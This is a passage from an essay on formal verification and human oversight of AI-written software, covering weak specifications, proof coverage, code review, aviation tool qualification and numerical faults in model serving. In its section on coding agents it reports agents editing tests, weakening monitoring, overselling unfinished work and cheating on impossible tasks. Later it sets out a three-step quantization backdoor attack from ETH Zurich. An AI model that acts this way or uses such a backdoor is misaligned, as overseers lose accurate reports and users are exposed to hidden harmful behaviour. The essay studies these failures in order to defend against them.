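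Even a precise definition of leakage can leave something out. Long before Spectre was disclosed in 2018, cryptographers were writing constant-time code, and a valid proof could show that such a program never used a secret to choose a branch or a memory address. Spectre could still make the program leak, because a processor that predicts wrongly executes steps that the program doesn't call for. Conoly and colleagues' leakage trace doesn't record those steps either. Researchers have since written stricter definitions that include them, but they first had to know that the steps could leak secrets.

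## Who controls the specification and the checker?

After Spectre, researchers could tighten the definition of a leak because they controlled that definition. Whoever can change a specification decides what the check accepts. The case for the restriction therefore assumes that people wrote or knowingly approved the specification, and that the AI can change neither it nor the checker. Both assumptions often fail in practice. Precise specifications take skill to write, so developers ask AI to draft them, and a coding agent can often edit a project's tests along with its code.

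### Sorting and the empty list

Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order:

for every position i except the last, out[i] ≤ out[i+1].

An empty list satisfies this, because it has no neighbouring elements that could be out of order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list therefore conforms, and it runs faster than any real sorting function. Further requirements rule out more wrong answers. With the input 3, 1, 3, they work like this:

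| Requirement added | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It contains every value from the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | None: only 1, 3, 3 passes |

The last requirement means the output must be a rearrangement of the input, and it makes the previous three unnecessary. The specification is now complete for a list of numbers, but for a list of orders sorted by date, it still doesn't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first.

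The essay *The Specification Spectrum* recommends tests that check a general rule on thousands of random inputs, but the rule in its own example is too weak. The example tests a sorting function by checking only that no element is larger than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass no matter how many inputs were tried. The essay also says that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application, which helps explain why people settle for weak ones.

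A specification is also worthless if its preconditions are impossible to meet. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave it a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). Kimina's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem can be proved despite its false conclusion. Similarly, any program meets a specification that covers only lists with fewer than zero elements.

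### When AI drafts the specification

Human-written specifications can be wrong or ambiguous. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one benchmark were wrong. Their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

AI makes similar mistakes. *VERINA* (2025) includes a case in which a model wrote "True" as the whole precondition, which removed every limit on the input. Another task stored numbers as lists of digits in reverse order and did not allow leading zeros. The model's postcondition did not rule out those zeros, so it accepted 2, 1, 0 (the number 012) when only 2, 1 was correct.

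*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) measured how often this happens. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex turned programming-contest problems into formal specifications, 527 of which compiled. When the researchers ran these on test cases, 191 (36%) did not match the problem's intent on at least one case. The other 336 passed, but some may also be faulty in ways the cases didn't reveal.

The same model then judged its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. About one in seven of the specifications it approved were faulty, so a developer who used the model as the only reviewer would often lock in a faulty specification.

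A model that sees the code before it writes the specification can copy the code's mistakes. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but actually returns the smaller. A model that reads the function may write "the result is no larger than either input", and the verifier will prove the faulty function correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both valid in form and consistent with the requirement. Verification failed in many of the other cases, which alerts the user. Cases where the verifier would accept the wrong program were rarer but more dangerous. For every model, more than half of these cases arose because the faulty code had misled the model, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. Specifications that were simply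 too weak were less common.

A simple precaution is to write the specification from the requirement alone, either before any code exists or using a model without access to the code. This doesn't work for refactoring, where the old code is the only reference.

### Showing people what a specification means

Someone who can't read Lean or Verus may still have to approve a specification written in one of them. Zeng and colleagues propose translating the formal text back into plain language so the user can compare the translation with the original request. In their experiments, one AI model (Grok 4) wrote the translation and another (Claude 4) compared it with the original problem.

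Translation works well for catching errors in a specification, but less well for catching omissions. "The output is in ascending order" is a faithful translation of the weak sorting specification, and many readers would approve it because they would assume the missing requirements. The translating model may also assume them and add them to the translation.

Zeng and colleagues therefore also check that the code and the specification imply each other:

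1. The verifier Dafny proves that the code meets the specification, as usual.
2. Dafny then considers an arbitrary output that the specification allows and tries to prove that it equals the code's output.

In one of their examples, a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be no smaller than a. The first step succeeds, but the second fails because, for 3 and 5, the code returns 5 while the specification would also allow 3 or 1,000. Showing the user the answer 1,000 makes the gap obvious without formal notation. The same check exposes a binary search specification that requires only a position within the list or −1, which a program could meet by always returning −1.

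The second step is too strict for specifications that deliberately leave a choice open, such as a database query whose results may come in any order. A specification that copies a bug from the code could also get a perfect score, because the two would still imply each other, so the user still has to compare the specification with the original request. The method was also hard for the AI models of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 76% of an earlier, simpler benchmark but none of the problems in VeriEquivBench, even with four attempts at each.

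Examples can also help, because someone who can't read a postcondition can still say whether 1, 1, 3 is a correct sorting of 3, 1, 3. *VerusEval* (2026) tests each specification on three kinds of case: a valid input with the correct output, a valid input with a wrong output, and an invalid input. The specification must accept the first and reject the other two. In the first two kinds of case, it must also accept the input itself. Otherwise, a specification that permitted no inputs would get credit for rejecting every wrong output.

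### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. A casual reader might conclude that these libraries are now free of bugs, but the theorems are narrower. They concern fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed arbitrary data to some of a library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of them. For each one, the statement is roughly:

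for every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

| Question | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | The absence of crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Whether the results are right, unless an assertion checks them |
| Which programs? | 239 single-threaded test programs, compiled for RISC-V processors | Functions that no test calls, and versions compiled for other processors |
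| Which inputs? | All inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Which machine? | A formal model of RISC-V and Linux | Any difference between the model and a real computer |

An image library that decoded every file as a black square could satisfy such a theorem. But if a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the proof covers that too. The size limit is generous, since the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits and ordinary fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The choice of processor matters more to most users, because most laptops and phones have x86 or Arm chips, and the proofs cover machine code for a different processor.

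OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted existing fuzz tests into the formal specifications. Claude therefore could not choose an easy property to prove. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far too many for anyone to read, but a reviewer needs only to read the statement being proved and trust the checker. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat that let data overflow its allotted memory. Where Claude had to patch a library to finish a proof, the guarantee applies only to the patched version.

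Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. This is a much stronger result than a proof that a program never crashes, because the standard describes what the output should be.

Announcements of proofs often need to be read this way. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips" in its SP1 Hypercube. SP1 Hypercube is software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and the "chips" are parts of it. Gunton later examined the result and found strong security properties for certain parts, along with known limits and some recently discovered gaps. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that the verification company Cryspen has begun revising its documentation to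 state more clearly what it has verified, against which specifications and under which assumptions.

### Agents that change tests or overstate results

Most programming involves no formal specification, only tests. Suppose an agent replaces the shop's list of orders with a set, and a test that expects four orders now gets three. The agent could make the test pass by restoring the list or by editing the test to expect three.

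*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the team behind the transcript-analysis tool Docent, examines records of coding sessions for two related faults. One is weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. The other is overselling, which includes calling unfinished work done, hiding errors and overstating certainty. Claude Opus 5 classified the sessions, and people checked some of its verdicts. It found overselling in 34.7% of sessions in the SWE-chat collection, but in only 5.7% of sessions from Transluce, an AI research organisation. Because the two rates differ sixfold, neither can be taken as representative of coding agents in general.

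Cheating is more common on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed runs that had counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate. SpecBench, a benchmark of larger programming projects, compares an agent's score on validation tests with its score on hidden tests. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code. Most of these failures came from neglected edge cases or features that didn't work together, and fewer came from deliberate tricks.

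Newer models generally cheat less often on a given benchmark, but people also give them harder work. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible tasks when it had no system prompt (standing instructions), compared with 45% for earlier Opus models. Impossible tasks also occur in real projects, such as when two tests contradict each other. An agent that can't change the tests therefore needs a way to report that they are wrong.

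Developers can stop an agent from editing the tests by keeping the official copies where the agent has no permission to write. Several other precautions follow from the same idea:

- Run the official tests in a fresh copy of the project, because an agent can also disable a test by changing the settings that decide which tests run.
- Take the result from the checker's own record and ignore the agent's summary.
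- Keep some tests hidden, as the stricter GPU benchmarks do.
- Require a separate request for any change to the specification, and have a person approve it before the agent changes the code to match.

The separate request matters because a one-line change to an expected result is easy to miss among a thousand lines of new code. With formal specifications, a prover can also help the reviewer by checking that the new specification accepts every input the old one accepted and allows no additional outputs for those inputs. If so, the change hasn't weakened any old guarantee. Changes that fail this check need a closer look. Researchers made a similar comparison by hand in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), with at least two checking each result for changes to the code and for weaker or stronger conditions.

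In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) built this separation into a system that verifies part of the messaging software Signal. An agent guided by people writes the specification. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust the specifications and processor description that the proofs depend on, which run to about 26,000 lines, or more than 500 pages at 50 lines to a page.

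### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Write protection doesn't help if the software that builds the checker is already corrupt. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a compiler could contain a backdoor that appears in no source code:

1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
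2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and then restores the original.

The source is now clean, but the executable compiler still contains the backdoor. When someone uses it to compile the clean source, the new compiler contains the backdoor too. Reading the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal the backdoor.

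David A. Wheeler developed a reply in the 2000s called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independently written compiler:

1. The second compiler compiles the clean source. The result, X, consists of different machine code from the suspect compiler, but it should behave as the source specifies.
2. X compiles the same source, producing Y.
3. The suspect compiler also compiles the same source, producing Z.

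If the suspect compiler matches its source, it is functionally equivalent to X, so Y and Z should be byte-for-byte identical. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, Z has the backdoor and Y doesn't. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. The second compiler may be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it translates this source correctly and doesn't contain the same backdoor. Wheeler applied the method to GCC. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, though the source itself could still contain malicious code. The method also requires the two compilers to be independent, which would be doubtful if the same AI model had written both.

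Another solution is to prove properties of the machine code itself, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did for Signal and Anthropic did for the 123 libraries. If the compiler inserts something that violates the specification, the proof fails, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as one reason to verify compiled x86 programs, and adds that the method works for programs written in many languages. These proofs depend on an accurate description of the processor, which is harder to write for x86 than for RISC-V.

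This restriction also prevents a mistake AI makes when describing a program in order to prove things about it. Tolmach and Klaus recount that a research team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database that follows a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

### Errors in proof checkers

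A machine-checked proof also depends on the proof assistant's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects the proof. The kernels of Lean and Rocq are much larger than the 300-line MetaMath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, because they support richer logics and must check large proofs quickly.

Kernels contain errors. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reported that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. The worst bugs let someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including "this program is correct". An honest user is unlikely to hit such a bug, but an AI that makes thousands of attempts and learns from whatever the kernel accepts is more likely to find one. The usual defence, which resembles Wheeler's, is to recheck the proof with a second, independently written checker. Mario Carneiro has written one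 for Lean that can recheck Lean's main mathematics library.

Faults can also lie outside the kernel. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random testing of a verified version of zlib written in Lean exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs use when they run. The proof was about the zlib code, so it remained valid, but anyone who ran the program also depended on the runtime.

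### What LLVM and GCC accept from AI

Compilers are part of the trusted base of most software, and the developers of the two main open-source ones have adopted rules for AI contributions. LLVM lets people use any tool, but they must read and review everything an AI writes before asking others to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains build files. LLVM's stated reason is that reviewers' time is scarce. Its example of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, which it calls "a strong signal of value and correctness". A person remains responsible for the change even when it includes such a proof.

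GCC's *AI Policy* is stricter. For now, the project declines any "legally significant" contribution that contains AI-written material or derives from it. "Legally significant" means roughly 15 lines or more, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). Maintainers may accept shorter pieces if the contributor labels them. A person who understands the change has to submit it, a person has to decide whether to include it, and no AI may add code to the project directly. Developers may still use AI to find bugs and help review changes. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

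The blog post *Why compiler people say no to AI-generated code* argues that such rules have a technical justification as well as a legal one, because a compiler change has to be right for every input and a language model can't guarantee that by itself. This is a good reason to demand proofs, but it doesn't explain GCC's 15-line limit. Even a one-line mistake can make a compiler produce wrong code, and a 200-line optimization could be proved safe. The limit makes more sense as a rule about copyright.

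GCC also makes an exception for test cases, which AI may write at any length. This lets AI contribute to the checker but hardly at all to the implementation, which seems to be the reverse of the restriction. It is less risky than it sounds because an additional test can only make the check stricter. A wrong test may reject good code until someone notices and removes it, but it can't cause the other tests to accept bad code. Bad code can get through if someone changes or deletes an existing test.

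## Can people oversee an artifact they cannot read?

Even with a good specification and a conformance check that nobody has tampered with, people may not understand what an AI has built. The "counterintuitive" circuit that Google put into its TPUs may be an example. Overseers need to know what the artifact does, find the cause when it fails, and change it when their requirements change. They can learn what it does from the conformance check, but the check helps much less with the other two tasks.

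### Knowing, diagnosing and changing

Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and an AI replaces its slow search with a hash table, which turns each name into a number and stores the name in the slot with that number. A prover confirms that both versions always give the same answers, so the owners know what the new program does without reading it.

Then one morning the site almost stops because someone has registered 100,000 names that all produce the same number. The program keeps them all in one slot and has to search it name by name. Every answer is still correct and the proof is still valid, because the specification doesn't cover running time. To find the cause, an engineer has to know that the program uses a hash table and how it turns names into numbers, neither of which is in the specification.

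The proof would be more useful if the site had given a wrong answer. The engineer could run the old version on the same data. If it gave the same wrong answer, the optimization couldn't have caused it, and the engineer could look for the fault in the specification or the data. If the two versions disagreed, something in the trusted base would have to be wrong.

Changing an optimized program can also require knowledge that the check doesn't provide. For example, AlphaDev's shortened sorting routine depends on an earlier step, and a programmer who changed that step without knowing this could break the routine. Rerunning the tests would show that the routine was broken but not why.

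Changing a readable version and optimizing again is often easier than editing the fast version. Programmers already work this way with compilers, editing the source code and almost never touching the machine code. GPU kernels also have readable versions, the short PyTorch programs that serve as their references. An unreadable implementation is much less of a problem if people keep the readable version and still have an optimizer. If they have had to shut the AI down, they can run the readable version instead, unless it is too slow to use or the implementation is a finished chip.

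### Should anyone read the code?

Chlipala wants people to stop auditing generated code. *Rewrite all the code all the time* predicts that source code will become disposable, as assembly language did once compilers could generate it, and that people will keep only the specification. When researchers discovered a new kind of attack or a faster algorithm, a company would update its specifications if necessary and regenerate all its programs. If people had to check the new code for mistakes every time, their attention would become the bottleneck, and Chlipala expects organizations that depend on such checks to fall behind.

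People can add a feature fairly easily by editing the specification. Stored data complicates this, because a regenerated program may arrange its database differently. In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala proposes requiring each new version to start from the old database. The old format then becomes part of the new specification, so developers have to save it even if a machine chose it.

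Diagnosis is harder, as Chlipala concedes. Some faults appear only at large scale, or involve other components that nobody has specified. Even SQL experts sometimes have to read the implementation, by studying the plan that a database engine generated for a slow query. Chlipala suggests a map linking each part of the generated code to the part of the specification that determined it, but regards the details as an open research problem. On the customer website, such a map would lead the engineer to the code for finding customers, but the engineer would still have to work out why that code was slow.

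The Redis programmer antirez also considers reading AI-written code mostly pointless, but wants people to control the ideas in it. Nobody can review 5,000 lines a day. Models write individual functions well and are weaker on overall design, so reading line by line puts the effort in the wrong place. It also takes time away from testing and from deciding what the software should do. antirez would rather have a file that describes each data structure in plain language, including its design and any tricks in the implementation. To change the program, someone would read the file and then instruct an agent.

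The website's engineer would have learned about the hash table at once from such a file. But no prover can compare plain language with code, so the file may be wrong or out of date. It could describe a published method instead of the actual code, as Claude's model of Etcd did. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' published opinions, predicts that teams that focus on intent and architecture will have a growing "comprehension debt", even if they review thoroughly. antirez still checks all AI-written code for Redis because many users will open the files and edit them by hand, but he expects the newest models to find more errors than a person would.

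An essay from htmx, a web-programming project, argues for reading the code. People who write code by hand understand it as they go, but someone has to read generated code to understand it, and reading code is usually harder than writing it. The essay rejects the comparison with compilers because a compiler is deterministic, its users keep the source code, and it produces only machine code, whereas a language model produces software of every kind. Chlipala's approach addresses much of these objections, because people keep the specification and a checker tests every new program against it.

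The essay recommends small changes that a person can follow. It says large ones may be acceptable in a mechanical refactoring but are "extremely dangerous" when they add new semantics, meaning new behaviour, to a program. An AI restricted to implementation never adds new semantics, but its changes need not be mechanical, so this advice does not clearly permit all of them. Renaming a function in 400 files leaves a programmer's understanding of the program intact. Replacing a search with a hash table also gives the same answers, but it introduces an idea that the programmer has to learn before diagnosing a slowdown.

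Another option is to have AI optimize its solutions for human intelligibility. The easiest solution for a model to find may be one that people struggle to work with. Training can make this worse, because it is simpler to reward code for passing tests than for being easy to build on. Intelligibility matters even if AI is better at programming than people are, because at least some people have to be able to verify what AI produces and step in when necessary.

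In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang describes rejecting any fix from a model that ezyang doesn't understand and telling the model to try another way until the change is obviously correct. Another attempt takes little effort. But this method would rule out an optimization if every fast version is hard to understand. In that case it makes more sense to keep a readable version and prove the fast one equivalent to it.

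### What reviewers notice

Reading code helps only if the reader understands it. Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand usually get nowhere until they understand it. But someone who reviews an AI's change after the tests have passed can approve it while mistakenly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found similar overconfidence in students asked to explain how devices such as can openers and sewing machines work.

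Reviewers also have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The number of proposed changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He, Agarwal and colleagues caution that this measure misses some defects, and it doesn't show whether anyone still understands the code.

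*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, not all of whom answered every question. Of those asked, 71% said that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, much as antirez recommends. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI, while 26% said this happened less often. More developers also reported an increase in subtly incorrect code than a decrease. In an interview, one described an AI repair that fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault in the way people almost always viewed their email, which the team realized only after accepting the change. A check that the repair left all other behaviour unchanged could have caught the fault.

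AI reviewers don't solve this problem. In the same survey, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzes 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or improvements, while human reviewers also shared knowledge and discussed how the code worked. A proof can replace some of the search for defects, but not those explanations.

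The evidence on changing code later is more reassuring. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial, developers changed other people's code by hand. The trial found no reliable difference in efficiency between developers working on code written with an AI assistant and those working on code written without one. But a person had helped write all of that code, so the result may not apply to code that an AI has optimized with no concern for human readers.

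People may also lose the skills they need for diagnosis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging.

Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies test their staff's understanding. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design, behaviour and failure modes without AI doing the analysis for them. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on that work. A proof of correctness alone wouldn't be enough, because the audit tests whether the staff understand the work.

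The auditors would only have to examine a random sample of projects. If staff would fail on a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75^17 is about 0.99. If they would fail on only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Nuclear regulators already examine the people who operate reactors, but reactors rest on better-understood principles than AI does.

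### How aviation decides which tools to trust

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. American and European regulators recognize it in the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The standard ranks software by the harm a failure could do, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to *qualify* a tool, which means gathering enough evidence about the tool to rely on its output without checking it.

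A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains. How much evidence developers need depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software. Rapita Systems, a company that makes verification tools, lists these tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

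| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use it to justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work reduced | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives, while TQL-5 has 14 and requires no evidence of how the tool was built. A program that turns diagrams into level A source code must meet TQL-1 if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. A compiler can insert errors too, but developers usually don't have to qualify it, because they test the compiled software.

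An AI optimizer could be treated like a compiler. Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that other tools can help verify an unqualified tool's output, alongside human reviews and analyses, if together they satisfy every objective for that output. An equivalence checker could do part of this verification. If nobody verified its verdicts, developers would have to qualify it, but only to TQL-4 or TQL-5, because it can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft. Relying on the AI's unchecked output at level A would require TQL-1.

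Equivalence doesn't satisfy every DO-178C objective, however. The standard also requires developers to trace source code to the requirements it implements, which is difficult if nobody understands the code.

At level A, developers must also do additional verification of any machine code that they can't trace directly to the source. LDRA, another maker of verification tools, quotes the standard's example of an array-bound check, which a compiler adds to stop a program from reading past the end of a list. No line of source code corresponds to this check, so tests could exercise every line without ever triggering it. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* describes an accepted method, in which developers identify the untraceable code that a compiler produces and verify it.

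The DO-178C wording quoted by Rapita Systems covers extra code from "a compiler, linker, or other means", which appears to include an AI. The more freely an AI rewrites machine code, the more of this verification developers will probably have to do. But the verification also gives them a record of where the machine code came from, much like the map that Chlipala proposes, and this record can help them find faults later.

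Regulators are adapting this scheme to AI tools. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, argues in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that the evidence required should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the AI. It proposes a risk-based filter to decide which AI tools need qualification. Under the existing rules, developers can use an unqualified AI tool if they independently verify its output.

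Qualifying the AI itself is much harder. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that qualification expects deterministic tools, whereas AI results are probabilistic. It also questions whether anyone can estimate an AI tool's error rates or explain its decisions. ELISA concludes that a person has to remain in the loop until the qualification standard changes. That person needs enough time and knowledge to do more than approve the AI's work, given how reviews thinned out at the company He and colleagues studied.

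In June 2026, ELISA reported that ED-324, an aviation standard on AI, was planned to be published at the end of the year. The draft of ISO 22440, a more general standard on AI and functional safety, includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

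## Does the boundary work when the thing being optimized is an AI system?

Aircraft software has written requirements, so developers can check an AI tool's work against them, but nobody has written requirements for most of what an AI model does. A language model consists of a program and a huge list of numbers called weights. Engineers can specify the program exactly, but not the weights. The program's specification would be: given these weights and this text, do these multiplications and additions, and return a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an automated training process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal.

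If an AI speeds up a finished model, the old version can serve as the specification, as the old program does in refactoring. But there is no finished model to compare with when the AI changes how a company trains its next one. People can still specify the training objective in advance, such as predicting the next token well, but many different sets of weights achieve it about equally well, and the resulting models may give the same user different advice.

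### What each optimization preserves

| Optimization | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel, same arithmetic in the same order | Every digit of the output | Time and energy |
| Reordered arithmetic | The result in exact arithmetic | The last digits, and sometimes the next token |
| Lower precision (quantization) | The program's structure and, roughly, the weights | Any output, usually by a little |
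| New training method | The aim of training | All the weights |

Systems such as LARK can prove that a new kernel computes the same function as the old one in exact arithmetic. The two kernels can still round differently, which matters more in a language model than in most programs because the model writes one token at a time and each choice affects all the later ones. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the seventh digit can change which one the model picks. If this happened at one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of diverging from the old kernel's at some point.

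Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in September 2025. It asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels add numbers in an order that depends on the number of requests. With kernels that always used the same order, all 1,000 answers matched, but the server ran more slowly.

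Both birthplaces are correct, so a reader would consider the change harmless. But no specification lists, for every question, which differences are harmless, so an automated check has no list to compare the change against.

Quantization changes a model's weights by storing them in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 at 4 bits, where each weight can have just 16 different values before scaling. Kurtic and colleagues reported in 2025 that 8-bit floating-point versions of the Llama 3.1 models lost essentially no accuracy on benchmarks, while 8-bit integer versions lost 1–3%. But a model's score can stay the same even if a tenth of its answers change, as when 50 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right.

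Quantization can also reveal behaviour that someone has hidden. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated an attack in 2024 and extended it in 2025 to a file format popular with people who run models at home:

1. The attacker trains a model to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code.
2. The attacker works out how far each weight can move and still round to the same quantized value.
3. The attacker retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight within those limits.

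The full-precision model passes its tests, but quantizing it restores the harmful behavior. Developers therefore have to test the version that people will run.

Errors can build up during training because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* explains that lower precision makes training faster and cheaper, but that rounding errors can accumulate over billions of operations and harm the model. Microscaling formats save space by using one scale factor for a group of low-precision numbers.

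A further problem arises in reinforcement learning, where companies often run the same weights in two programs. A fast serving program generates the model's answers, and a training program then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The adjustment assumes that both programs assign the same probability to each answer. If the training program's probability for each token is 0.1% lower, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is 37% of the serving program's. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also when the two programs gave identical probabilities.

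Either program could have passed a reasonable tolerance test by itself. The specification also has to require them to agree with each other.

A new training method goes further than any of these. Engineers can compare the old and new models on benchmarks, but benchmarks test only a sample of behaviour, and nobody expects the two models to give the same answers. An AI that is allowed to choose the training method helps decide what the next model will be like, even if people have fixed the aim and the data.

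### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and holds all three versions to "strict equivalence standards". *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes how three faults nevertheless gave users worse answers for several weeks. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The other two arose in the software for TPUs.

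In the first TPU fault, a misconfigured speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted from August 25 to August 28 for two Opus models and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The second concerned how Claude chooses its next token. The software discards the unlikely tokens and picks at random from the rest, weighted by probability. The model calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs those faster. As a result, different operations could rank different tokens as the most probable.

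Extra precision can cause an error. As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.3012. One operation finds this maximum in 32 bits, and the next keeps every token whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. In the 16-bit format, 0.3012 rounds to about 0.3008, so the second operation drops the most probable token.

Anthropic had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround. This exposed another fault, in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method gained speed by tolerating mistakes about the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after the method, or on whether debugging tools were on.

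Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed. It added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only on September 12, 18 days after the faulty code went out. Benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

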